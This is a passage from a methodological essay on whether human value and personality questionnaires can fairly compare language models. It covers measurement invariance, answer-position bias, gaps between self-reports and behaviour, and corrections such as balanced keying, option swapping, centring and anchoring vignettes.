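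In the one case Sokolov could check, the effect was small. Countries' average scores on the choice questions correlated at −0.499 with people's willingness to fight for their country, and at −0.443 after he corrected the choice scores for measurement error. He couldn't make the same correction for the rest of the index because it had failed at the configural level. In *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues agree with the critics on the claim in their title, but also agree with Welzel that the standard test can mislead when the data violate its assumptions.

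The two sides disagree about what an index is. Most users of factor models treat a score as reflective, meaning that something behind the answers causes them, so the items should correlate. Welzel and Inglehart call their index formative, meaning that the items together define it. A decathlon score is also formative. People accept it as valid even though good shot-putters are often poor distance runners, and the strength of that relationship may differ between countries without making the scores unfair.

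Meuleman and colleagues answer that Welzel's side has given too little theoretical reason for reading values this way. Sokolov adds that a formative index still needs comparable parts, just as a decathlon needs stopwatches that run at the same speed in every stadium. But Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, also notes that the items of a formative measure don't have to correlate, so the critics' usual methods can't test its quality.

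Some methodologists reject the requirement on other grounds. They point out that a drug can help some patients more than others and still have a meaningful average effect. By analogy, two groups can differ by 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4 points on three items and still have an average gap of 0.6. A researcher who decides that the third item is biased and drops it will report 0.2. The researcher can't tell from the ratings which figure is right, because they would look the same whether the third item is biased or captures a part of the value on which the groups really differ. To choose, the researcher needs an argument about what the item means. This applies to the PVQ-RR, which measures each value with three portraits.

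Bratt takes a middle position in *Benefits of a pragmatic approach*, accepting group averages as descriptions but warning against using them in more advanced analyses, where their standard errors can easily understate the uncertainty. Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020) are stricter and hold that researchers can't confidently rank countries by their latent means without scalar invariance.

### Which side helps someone who compares models?

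Someone comparing models could adopt the formative reading, on which A's tradition score is only its average rating of certain portraits. If A's average is higher than B's, then A scores higher on tradition, whatever produced the ratings. But this no longer implies that A's answers will favour tradition in other settings. Inferring that would require treating the portraits as signs of something beyond them, which makes unequal intercepts and loadings a concern again.

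External linkages would be a better defence, but they would have to show that models with higher PVQ scores for a value behave differently from models with lower ones. Neither Hadar-Shoval and colleagues' dilemmas nor the comparison in *STONIC* shows this. Welzel can cite decades of correlations between countries, but no similar evidence yet supports comparing models by their PVQ scores.

The questionnaire's record with people also can't justify such a comparison, and that record is mixed. Sokolov mentions that the 21-item version used in the European Social Survey had problems with invariance, and that a refined instrument by Schwartz later proved approximately invariant across European countries. Those results concern loadings and intercepts among Europeans, and a language model might have different ones.

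### A model is one respondent

Cross-national surveys question hundreds or thousands of people in each country, and researchers estimate the loadings from how their answers vary together. Model A gives one set of answers, or many near-copies of it, so there is no group of respondents from which to estimate A's loadings. Sühr and colleagues observe that researchers disagree about whether to treat a model as an individual or as a whole population.

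Sühr and colleagues treated GPT-4 as a population by giving it a 60-item Big Five inventory 100 times at temperature 1, keeping its earlier answers in the context. Among people, an item about being inventive has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explains about 36% of the variance in the answers. In GPT-4's runs, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance, and the item didn't load above 0.3 on any of the five traits. They had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

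This is good evidence against treating GPT-4's runs as a hundred people, but much weaker evidence about comparisons between GPT-4 and another model. If GPT-4 had one perfectly stable level of open-mindedness, θ would not vary between runs, and only chance or the earlier answers in the context could make the items vary together. The loadings would then be low even on a questionnaire that separated GPT-4 from other models perfectly. The 18 constant items are as consistent with a stable disposition as with a habit of answering that reflects no disposition.

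Four of the same researchers tested personality inventories on language models in 2023, in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They created variation by telling a model to play different people, or by setting its first answer at random and letting it continue. According to Sühr and colleagues' summary of that work, the models' answers did not vary together as people's do, and the inventory was not invariant between humans and models under any of these set-ups. Some models trained to follow instructions also chose the same option for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. This pulls their average scores towards the middle of the scale, where many people also score, so a researcher who looked only at averages could mistake the pattern for a human-like personality.

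The models in these tests are old, and the tests measure personality rather than values. Using personas also creates a problem that better models won't remove. A model that plays a hundred characters convincingly may reproduce the human factor loadings because it has learned how people's answers correlate. In that case, the loadings don't show how the items work when the model answers without a persona.

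For a comparison of A with B, the natural respondents are different models, but there are too few of them. Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models, and the PVQ-RR has 57 items. With fewer respondents than items, the standard test of fit can't be computed for the whole questionnaire. A factor model with 19 correlated values requires estimating 57 loadings, 57 noise variances and 171 correlations between values, or 285 quantities before any intercepts. Even the 106 models in Zhang and colleagues' study would be far too few for that.

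Researchers could test one value at a time, which needs fewer estimates, but they would still have to split the panel into groups. In Meyer and colleagues' panel, the proprietary group would have only ten models. If two portraits correlated at 0.6 in that group, the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89. Loadings estimated from such correlations could differ greatly between the two groups without the test detecting the difference, so passing the test would be weak evidence that the loadings are equal.

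Running each model many times doesn't fill the gap. A standard formula from survey sampling, which Didenko and colleagues cite, gives the factor by which clustered answers inflate the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of runs per model and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same model. With 20 models, 100 runs each and a ρ of 0.9, the design effect is about 90, so the 2,000 completed questionnaires carry about as much information about models in general as 22 independent ones. Didenko and colleagues also warn that with panels of 11 to 20 models, a significance test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8–12% of the time.

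Even these calculations treat the models as independent, which they often aren't. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard of about 4,500 models, many of which derive from a few pre-trained ones. Adding twenty variants of one model to a panel makes it look larger without showing how the items work for other models. And no one has settled what the panel should represent, since people will also want to compare models that don't exist yet.

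### Tests made for AI

Sühr and colleagues (2025, revised May 2026) compare giving a personality test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot had died. They want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and to build new tests around characteristics on which models differ, with items calibrated on models.

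Much of their argument is about comparing models with people, and that part does not affect the comparison of A with B. If an item has a loading of 0.60 in people and 0.25 in every model, the human norms are useless for models, but a higher score still indicates a higher latent position. Comparing two models requires the items to have the same intercepts and loadings in both.

Sühr and colleagues argue that this can't be taken for granted either. Their example is MMLU, a collection of exam questions that includes 1,763 on law and 303 on chemistry. If training on legal texts raises a model's accuracy in law by ten points, its average over these two subjects rises by 8.5 points. The same improvement in chemistry would raise the average by only 1.5. It would be odd to say that the legal training had made the model so much more intelligent, so the average can't measure intelligence equally well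 in models with different training.

The same thing can happen with values. Training model A to deny having a religion might lower its rating of the PVQ's religious portrait but not its ratings of the other tradition portraits. That item would then function differently for A than for a model without that training. Developers train their models differently and publish few details, so a researcher often can't tell which items such training has affected.

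Sühr and colleagues accept a leaderboard as a ranking of performance on a particular set of questions, such as MMLU, but object when someone presents it as a measurement of intelligence. This is close to the formative reading of a value score and has the same limitation, because the ranking then describes only performance on those questions.

A test built for AI would avoid the mismatch with human norms, but it would still have to be invariant between models, meaning that its items would need the same intercepts and loadings in A as in B. Its designers would have to check this with the same small panels of related models. Sühr and colleagues list the choice of respondent, the choice of sample and the speed at which models change as open problems, and they offer no finished test that solves them.

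They do point to an advantage over comparing countries, since an experimenter can change a model and observe what happens to its answers. For instance, one could train A and B on the same texts praising old customs and see whether their tradition scores rise equally. Equal rises would support equal loadings if the training had moved both latent positions by the same amount, but the researcher would have to justify that assumption separately because θ is unobserved.

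## Do stable rankings show that a comparison is sound?

A researcher can also change the conditions of a test and check whether the models keep their order. If model A scores higher than model B on every topic and in every language and role, it seems reasonable to conclude that A really has more of the value. The strongest evidence for comparing models comes from checks like this.

### Twenty models under changing conditions

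GYROval, a benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, places models on two axes from Inglehart and Welzel, one from sacred to secular values and the other from obedient to emancipative values. Each of its 224 items describes a situation and offers two legitimate courses of action, one for each end of an axis. A model's score on an axis is the share of its answers at the secular or emancipative end, from 0 to 1.

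The questionnaire has one item for every combination of seven topics, four roles and eight narrower values, such as autonomy and scepticism. Depending on the role, the model gives advice, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges what someone else did. Twenty models answered all the items in English at temperature zero. Two of them, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical answers throughout, leaving 19 distinct sets of answers. Eleven models also answered a Russian translation and repeated the English items at the temperature their developers recommend.

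The scores depended heavily on the role and the topic. The models averaged 0.57 when they acted as agents and 0.80 when they judged other people's behaviour. They averaged 0.55 on scientific topics and 0.76 on family topics. Switching to Russian moved a model's score by only about 0.03 on average, and changing the temperature had no significant effect.

To measure how well the rankings agreed across conditions, Didenko and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W. For n models ranked under m conditions, one adds up each model's ranks and calculates S, the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If there are no ties,

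W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same total. Suppose three roles rank three models in the order A, B, C, and a fourth ranks them B, A, C. The totals are 5, 7 and 12, and their average is 8, so S is 9 + 1 + 16 = 26 and W is 312/384, or 0.81.

The W of m unrelated rankings averages 1/m rather than 0. This average is 0.25 for four rankings and 0.5 for two, so a W of 0.51 is well above chance for four roles but barely above it for two languages. Didenko and colleagues accounted for this with a permutation test. For each comparison, they generated 20,000 sets of random rankings and found the value of W that only 5% of the sets exceeded.

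| What changed | Conditions | Models | W, sacred–secular | W, obedient–emancipative | W, both axes | Exceeded by 5% of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Topic | 7 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Language | 2 | 11 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Temperature | 2 | 11 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

All twelve values of W are above chance. Converting W into the average rank correlation between pairs of conditions, (mW − 1)/(m − 1), allows comparison of rows with different numbers of conditions. This average ranges from 0.35 for roles to 0.99 for temperature, both on the sacred–secular axis.

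Rankings can agree more than chance would predict and still depend on the conditions, so Didenko and colleagues also estimated how well they would agree if the conditions made no difference. For roles and topics, they did this by shuffling items between conditions. On the sacred–secular axis, the average correlation between roles was 0.35, compared with the 0.56 expected if roles made no difference. In seven of eight such tests, the observed agreement was lower than at least 98% of the values expected under perfect stability.

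The order of the models changes with the conditions, mostly in the middle of the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes. T-Lite moved between 19th and 4th place on the emancipative axis, and gpt-oss-120b between 4th and 18th on the other. Didenko and colleagues trust the order at the extremes and warn against interpreting small differences in the middle.

Trhlik and colleagues (2026) found an average W of 0.66 for emotions and personality traits in texts that nine models wrote in five contexts. They concluded that the rankings were not invariant, although their W is similar to the values for roles and topics in the table. One reason for the different conclusions is that they compared W with perfect agreement, while Didenko and colleagues compared it with chance. W also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. The models in the study by Trhlik and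 colleagues typically differed by 0.3 percentage points, while average scores on GYROval ranged from 0.551 to 0.839. Small errors mostly swap models with similar scores, so a high W for a varied panel is little help in deciding between two such models.

### A stable bias also gives a stable ranking

Psychologists distinguish between a test's reliability, which is how consistent its results are, and its validity, which is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. Agreement between rankings is evidence of reliability. To see how far it supports validity, suppose a model's score is θ + b + e, where b is a response bias that stays the same in every condition and e is an error that changes. If the three are independent, the correlation between models' scores in two conditions is

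R = (σ_θ² + σ_b²) / (σ_θ² + σ_b² + σ_e²)

The latent position and the bias contribute to R in exactly the same way, so R can be close to 1 even if the models hardly differ in their values. The correlation between the scores and θ is

√(R(1 − π_b))

where π_b is, as before, the share of σ_θ² + σ_b² that comes from bias. With an R of 0.95 and the bias share of 84% that Meyer and colleagues found for neuroticism, this correlation is only 0.39.

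This matters for GYROval because the two options always appeared in the same order. Didenko and colleagues could identify from the wording which option raises the score for 141 items, and that option came second in 129 of them. In each role, the models' average share of second-option answers was within 0.006 of their average score. The score is therefore nearly the same as how often a model picks the second option.

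Suppose models A and B have the same values and, judging by content alone, would choose the emancipative option in 50% of cases as agents and 70% as judges. A always decides on content, so it scores 0.50 and 0.70. B picks the second option in 30% of cases regardless of content. If the emancipative option always comes second, B scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65 as an agent and 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79 as a judge. B leads in both roles, and would also lead in every topic and language if its habit stayed the same.

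Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for one slot would add a constant offset to a model's score. In a pilot study they tried both orders and found no substantial effect, but they have no record of the models, the number of items, or the size of the effect. They plan to repeat the test with both orders.

*STONIC* gives some idea of how large such offsets can be. Its researchers presented pairs of responses in both orders and measured how often each model chose the first one. All 18 configurations (models with fixed settings) that gave enough usable answers had a significant position preference, ten for the first position and eight for the second. The rate of choosing the first response ranged from 11 percentage points below an even split to 16 above it. On a test that always put the counted option in the same position, two such models could differ by 27 points without differing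 in their values. The models' average scores on GYROval span 29 points. The 27-point difference is an extreme case, and *STONIC* tested only open-weight models on different items, so most of GYROval's spread may well be real, but its rankings can't show whether it is.

A preference for one position can't explain all the GYROval results. A model that ignored the content of the options would score the same in every role, but the average score changed by 0.22 between roles. The models clearly respond to the content. It is less clear how much of the difference between their scores comes from their values.

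The roles also affected some models much more than others. On the emancipative axis, the difference between a model's highest and lowest role scores was 0.07 for DeepSeek v3.2 and 0.46 for GigaChat 2 Max. In the agent role, DeepSeek picked the second option 16 percentage points more often than GigaChat over both axes, but in the judge role it did so 9 points less often. Changing the role therefore does not shift these two models' answers in the same way, even though the ranking of all twenty models is fairly stable.

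Even a model's stability across roles could come from a position preference. In the example above, B's score changes by 0.14 between roles and A's by 0.20, because B's habit makes up part of its score in both roles. The only models with little sensitivity to role on both axes, Mistral Medium 3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also the three that picked the second option most often. A strong preference for secular and emancipative answers would produce the same pattern.

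Didenko and colleagues offer evidence from inside some open-weight models that the choices reflect more than surface habits. They averaged a model's internal activations for each of its two answers and took the difference between the averages. Inserting this difference while the model was answering reversed between 50% and 100% of the choices. This shows that the difference influences the answer, but not that it represents a value. Because the counted option nearly always came second, the difference could instead represent "pick the second option", and inserting it would still reverse the choices.

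### Do self-descriptions match behaviour?

Testing validity requires a criterion, an independent measure of what the questionnaire is supposed to capture. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour. The study's 300 questionnaire items concern things that language models do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, so a poor result could not be blamed on questions about human life. One item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for".

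Twenty-five models from 17 developers each answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, produced scales for five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. These scales are excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for all five, and the models' scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more with their scores from the last 15.

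Each model then wrote five responses to each of 20 ordinary user requests. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these 2,500 responses on the five traits. Three language models also rated the responses, and each rated all of them except those from its own developer's models. Contreras averaged the ratings for each model and calculated correlations across the 25 models, so the results describe differences between models.

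| Trait | Self-report and human ratings (95% interval) | Human and judge ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Mean | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.18) | 0.51 | |

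By the formula used earlier for random pairs, a correlation of 0.09 means that questionnaire scores and human ratings would put two models in the same order on a trait about 53% of the time. For the judges, whose correlation with the human ratings was 0.51, the figure would be about 67%. Some individual mismatches between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings are large. Llama 4 Maverick's answers placed it as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6's answers placed it about two standard deviations less guarded than average, and people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

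A low correlation counts against the questionnaire only if the human ratings reliably distinguish the models. If the ratings were pure noise, even a perfect questionnaire wouldn't correlate with them. Contreras checked this by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves, correlating the halves across models and correcting for the smaller number of ratings in each half. The correlation one can expect to observe is

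r_observed = r_true × √(R_x R_y)

where R_x is the reliability of the questionnaire and R_y that of the ratings. With an R_y of only 0.1, a perfect questionnaire would show a correlation of about 0.32 at most.

For guardedness, the square root is about 0.78. If the true correlation between self-reported and actual guardedness were 0.5, the observed correlation should be near 0.39, well above the interval's upper limit of 0.16. The negative finding is therefore convincing for guardedness. It is weaker for responsiveness and boldness, because a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.35, and both intervals include that value. The average over the five traits is more precise than any single result, and its upper limit of 0.18 makes a moderate relationship unlikely overall.

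Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation is 0.40, or 0.71 after correction for unreliability, although the interval for the uncorrected figure includes zero. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in a model's responses. Contreras suggests that the scale measures how much unrequested elaboration people perceive.

The questionnaire also contained 60 items that described a scenario and asked which of four responses the model would give. The rankings from these items were almost uncorrelated with those from the agree–disagree items on the same topics (average correlation −0.07). The rankings were therefore stable across repeated runs but not across question formats. Didenko and colleagues used one format and one prompt template throughout, so their results don't show whether the GYROval ranking would hold in a different format.

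Whether a scale appears valid also depends on what it is checked against. For responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. A researcher who had checked the scale only against language models would have thought that it worked. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04, without correction for multiple tests) and could be due to chance. If it is real, a shared idea of what a helpful assistant is like may influence both models' self-reports and their ratings of other models.

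None of the five traits is a value, so the 0.09 is not an estimate for the PVQ. The criterion also uses only 20 requests, and others might have brought out different behaviour. The result is still a warning about value questionnaires, because the PVQ also relies on self-description and researchers often defend it with the same kinds of internal evidence.

### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

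Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, also compared models with one another, but used established human tests. They gave 17 models the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The last is the closest to a value questionnaire, since it measures how strongly a respondent endorses care, fairness, group loyalty, authority and purity.

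For each test, the researchers chose a task in which the trait it measures might affect a model's behaviour. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words associated with gender stereotypes. The models also recommended neighbourhoods to people moving to large US cities, and the researchers checked whether white users got better-off areas than Black users with otherwise identical profiles. For morality, the models gave advice on realistic dilemmas, and GPT-4o assessed whether the advice supported the value at stake.

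The tests were moderately reliable. When the researchers reworded the items, most models kept their answers about as consistently as 150 people did. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept its answer on only 19% of the sexism items, and Llama 3.1 8B on 28% of the racism items.

The tests also correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Across models, the correlation was 0.47 between sexism and racism, 0.43 between respect for authority and benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure and need men's protection), and −0.37 between fairness and hostile sexism. Psychologists would normally count this as evidence of validity.

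But the test scores did not predict how the models performed on the tasks. For the moral foundations, the correlations were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so the models with the lowest test scores tended to show the most bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism test and give more biased housing recommendations.

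Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter doesn't. This could also explain why the tests correlated with each other. A model that has learned to reject offensive statements will get low scores for both sexism and racism, regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. Song and colleagues suspect that a similar mechanism affects the PVQ.

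A negative correlation is worse for a comparison than no correlation, because it makes the ranking misleading rather than just uninformative. These correlations are uncertain, however. The researchers had to leave one model out of the tasks, and a moderate correlation across the remaining 16 can easily arise by chance. They also used only one task per trait, and a model could be sexist in ways other than using stereotyped words in letters.

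### Agreement within a model

*STONIC* examines the PVQ itself and reports a correlation of 0.04 between the PVQ-40 and free text. But like the low correlations that Song and colleagues found, this concerns the order of the ten values within each model, so it doesn't directly show whether the PVQ misstates the gap between two models.

Suppose that model A's free answers score 2 on power, 3 on tradition and 4 on benevolence, and that model B scores one point higher on each. If the PVQ adds three points to power and subtracts three from benevolence for both models, A scores 5, 3 and 1, and B scores 6, 4 and 2. The PVQ has reversed the order of the values within each model, but B is still one point ahead of A on all three.

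The free-text profiles are also an uncertain standard for judging the PVQ. The researchers used automatic methods to identify values in the models' answers, and their main method found none in 47% of the answers. They compared it and three other methods with a fifth, and the correlations on individual texts ranged from 0.31 to 0.98. Poor measurement of the free answers could therefore partly explain their near-zero correlation with the PVQ.

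The five scoring methods nevertheless produced almost identical rankings of the models on an index of how consistent each model's answers were. The rankings from the other four methods correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the ranking from the main one. But every version of the index included the same measure of how well a model's ratings matched its choices, and the share of answers that could be scored was also similar across versions. *STONIC* therefore concludes that the agreement between rankings can't validate the value labels.

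### Where ratings did predict choices

Some results are more favourable to questionnaires. In *STONIC*, models rated possible responses to a situation one at a time and also chose between pairs of them. In the 17 configurations with usable data, the models chose the response they had rated higher more often than chance in all four collections of situations. The median rate was about 73%, counting ties as half. Ten configurations also passed every check set in advance. The ratings evidently contain information about what a model will choose.

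A model's ratings predict the order of its values in another task less well when that task is less like rating. The median correlation between the two orders was 0.73 for ratings and choices, but 0.43 for ratings and free answers. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but chose a different response in all eight comparisons that included it. When the model wrote its own answer, it focused on legal options, safety and regaining control.

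Contreras reports that Serapio-García and colleagues (2025) found that instructing a model to adopt a personality changed the texts it wrote in the expected direction. This shows that a personality described in words can carry over into a model's writing, but not that smaller differences between two models without such instructions do too.

The evidence on values themselves is weaker. Didenko and colleagues cite Kovač and colleagues, who found correlations below 0.3 between models' expressed values and their behaviour in a donation task. They also cite Shen and colleagues, who compared the weight a model gave to a value with its ratings of the corresponding actions. Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3, and several were negative or not significant.

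A direct test of the PVQ, using tasks that don't ask models to describe themselves, would need many models. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40, the figure for verbosity, would take about 50.

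## Which corrections make a comparison more trustworthy?

Researchers can remove particular errors from a comparison even before anyone has tested the PVQ against behaviour on that scale. Each correction relies on an assumption about the form of the error, so it can remove one error completely and leave a larger one untouched.

### Items that point both ways

Balanced keying removes response bias, as the keying formula showed, but the two kinds of item don't have to be equally numerous. A researcher can average each kind separately. Let F be a model's average rating on the forward-keyed items and R its average on the reverse-keyed items before flipping. Meyer and colleagues estimate the latent position and the response bias as

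θ̂ = m + (F − R)/2

b̂ = (F + R)/2 − m

If A averages 5.0 on the forward-keyed items and 2.8 on the reverse-keyed ones, and the midpoint m is 3.5, its estimated position is 4.6 and its estimated bias is 0.4. Averaging the two kinds of item separately removes the bias even with three forward-keyed items and one reverse-keyed item, whereas an ordinary average of those four would keep half of it. The uneven split does make the estimate less precise. If all items are equally noisy, the standard error is about 15% larger than with two items of each kind.

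The PVQ has no reverse-keyed portraits, so someone would have to write them. This is difficult because not caring about a value is different from opposing it. An older questionnaire of Schwartz's, described in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016), separates the two by offering 0 for "not important" and −1 for "opposed to my values". A hypothetical portrait such as "She sees no point in keeping up old customs" mixes them. A respondent who loves customs will reject it, but so may one who merely has nothing against them.

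Balanced keying also leaves social desirability bias in place, because reversing an item also reverses which answer is flattering. A researcher could instead ask the model to choose between equally attractive portraits of two different values. This removes the flattering answer if both models being compared rate the same portraits as attractive, but the choice only shows which value a model ranks higher.

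### Reversing the labels

An easier correction is to keep the portraits but reverse the answer scale on half of them, so that 6 means "not like me at all" and 1 means "very much like me". Suppose a model's unbiased answer is θ and it leans towards high numbers by b. On a normal item it answers θ + b. On a reversed item it answers 7 − θ + b, which becomes θ − b when the researcher converts it back, so the two answers average to θ.

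Reversing the labels on every item doesn't remove the bias from a comparison. It changes θ + b to θ − b throughout, so the score gap still contains the difference in bias, with the opposite sign. Meyer and colleagues tried this reversal on open-weight models, and the apparent agreement between items still depended strongly on the keying. They suggest reversing the labels on half the items, but haven't tested it.

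The method would remove a preference for high numbers, or for the last answer, if the reversal doesn't change that preference. It wouldn't remove a preference for the words "like me", because that preference follows the words when they move. Results from the normal and reversed items would then match, but both would be too high. A model might also overlook the reversal and answer as if 6 still meant "very much like me". Converting those answers back to the normal scale would pull the model's score towards the midpoint.

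Each value in the PVQ-RR has three portraits, so a researcher can't reverse the rating labels on exactly half of them. Reversing the labels on one portrait leaves a third of the bias in the value's score. Averaging the result with a second run, in which the labels are reversed on the other two portraits instead, removes the remaining bias but requires 114 ratings instead of 57.

### Asking in both orders

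For questions with two options, the usual remedy is to ask each question twice, swapping the options the second time, and average the answers. This doubles the number of queries. It removes the advantage an option gets from always being in a model's preferred position, but it doesn't always restore the correct score.

In the earlier example, model B picks the second option 30% of the time regardless of its content. When judging other people's behaviour, models A and B would both choose the emancipative option in 70% of cases on content alone. If that option always comes second, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.79. If it always comes first, B scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Averaging B's scores over both orders gives 0.64, which turns its nine-point lead over A into a six-point deficit.

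This happens because the swap divides B's careless answers evenly between the two options, which pulls its score towards one half. If q is the share of emancipative choices that B would make on content alone and s is how often it picks the second position regardless, the average is

(1 − s)q + s/2

The error disappears only when q is one half, but the scores from the two orders can be used to correct it. The difference between B's two scores, 0.79 − 0.49, gives s = 0.30, and dividing 0.49 by 1 − s gives the correct 0.70. This correction assumes that B's careless answers always favour the same position. If some go to the first option and others to the second, the difference between the scores understates the number of careless answers. Researchers should therefore publish the results for each order as well as the average.

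Putting the options in a random order takes no extra work and often does nearly as well. On a questionnaire with 224 items, the number in GYROval, an uneven draw would typically move B's score by only about one percentage point compared with an exactly even split. The score would still be pulled towards one half, and with only one order per item, we couldn't tell which individual answers depend on position.

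The number of queries needed to test every order rises quickly with the number of options. Ten options have more than 3.6 million possible orders, but ten queries are enough to put each option in every position once.

### Centring

Centring works on questionnaires that already exist, including the PVQ. The researcher subtracts a model's average rating over all items from each of its value scores. If the model's raw score on value v is θ_v + b, and θ̄ is its average latent position over the values, the centred score is

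(θ_v + b) − (θ̄ + b) = θ_v − θ̄

Centring subtracts a model's average score from each of its scores. This removes response bias of any size, provided the bias is the same for every value, but it also removes any real difference in how much models care about the values overall. Suppose A scores 5.8 on benevolence and 3.8 on power, while B scores 4.8 and 2.8. A's average is 4.8 and B's is 3.8, so both models get centred scores of +1 and −1. Centring removes the one-point gap between their raw scores, whether it came from a difference in response bias or from A caring more about both values.

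Centred scores compare how much priority models give a value relative to their other values, not how much they care about it overall, and the two comparisons can disagree. If model A scores 5.0 on tradition and averages 4.8 across all values, while model B scores 4.5 and averages 3.9, their centred scores are 0.2 and 0.6. B gives tradition a higher priority among its values, even if A's higher raw score correctly shows that A cares more about it.

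Schwartz considers this the right comparison because he thinks trade-offs between values guide behaviour. Going to church, for example, may express tradition but go against hedonism. Relatedly, Rudnev (2020) argues in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values* that this kind of correction is closely linked to defining values by their order of importance. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centred scores for comparing the priorities of people or groups. It considers raw scores appropriate for studying the structure of the questionnaire and for using several values together to predict something else.

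Schwartz's more common correction keeps the raw scores and adds each respondent's average rating to the statistical analysis as a separate variable. This avoids standardising, which divides a respondent's scores by their spread and can magnify errors in single answers. But estimating the variable's effect requires many respondents, so this correction can't be used with only models A and B.

Centring also spreads a difference on one value over all the others. The 21-item PVQ has three items for universalism and two for each of the other nine values. Suppose models A and B give identical ratings, except that A rates each universalism item one point higher. A's average rating is then 3/21, or about 0.14, higher than B's. After centring, A scores about 0.86 higher than B on universalism and 0.14 lower on each of the other nine values. A researcher who reports these ten gaps as separate findings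 will include nine that centring created.

Borg and Bardi object that centring discards people's average ratings, which may reflect how strongly values in general guide them. In six samples, they found that these averages correlated at 0.978 or more with the first principal component of the ten values. That component accounted for 27–46% of the variation, so centring removes a large part of the variation in the data.

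In a survey of 54,673 Europeans, they also found that the average correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and at 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself. The correlation between valuing self-direction and having a sense of direction fell from 0.23 with raw scores to 0.11 with centred scores. Raw scores gave the largest correlation for all eight outcomes they examined.

This supports raw scores less than it seems to, because the outcomes were also self-reports and several used agree–disagree scales. Someone who tends to agree with statements will get high value ratings and also seem to have a positive outlook. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre ratings, and the objection to centring is weaker still for language models. If response bias affects models' value ratings as much as it affected their personality ratings, most of the difference between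 their average ratings will come from bias.

Centring doesn't correct an error that affects some values more than others. If a bias toward socially desirable answers adds a point to model B's benevolence score and takes a point off its power score, B's average doesn't change, so centring leaves both errors in place. It also doesn't correct a stretched scale or recover ratings cut off at the top of the scale.

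### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes to compare levels across people who use the same answer scale differently. A vignette is a short description of an invented person, whom the respondent rates on the same scale as themselves. For tradition, one vignette might describe Maria, who celebrates her village's feast day every year but otherwise lives as she likes, and another might describe Josef, who keeps every custom his grandparents kept. The researcher asks how important tradition is to Maria, to Josef and to the respondent.

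| | Maria | Itself | Josef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Model B | 4 | 5 | 6 |

B rates itself a point higher than A does, but it also rates Maria and Josef a point higher. Both models place themselves halfway between the two. If v is Maria's actual position, subtracting A's rating of Maria from its rating of itself gives

(θ_A + b_A) − (v + b_A) = θ_A − v

The same subtraction for B gives θ_B − v, and the difference between the results is the true gap.

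This correction requires two assumptions. The first, vignette equivalence, is that A and B interpret the descriptions in the same way, so v is the same for both. If B interprets a feast day as a sign of deep piety and A interprets it as a party, the correction adds an error. The second, response consistency, is that each model uses the scale in the same way when rating itself as when rating other people.

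The second assumption is doubtful for language models. A model that denies having traditions of its own may still rate Maria without difficulty. Vignettes can't remove differences that arise only when a model describes itself, like those Plisiecki and colleagues seem to have found. They are better suited to correcting a general habit of giving high ratings.

Vignettes also make the questionnaire longer. Two for each of the 19 values would add 38 ratings. The PVQ's question would also have to change, because "how much like you is this person?" isn't about how important a value is to Maria. And if B rates both Josef and itself 6, the researcher can't tell whether B's position is higher than Josef's.

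### How much bias would explain the gap?

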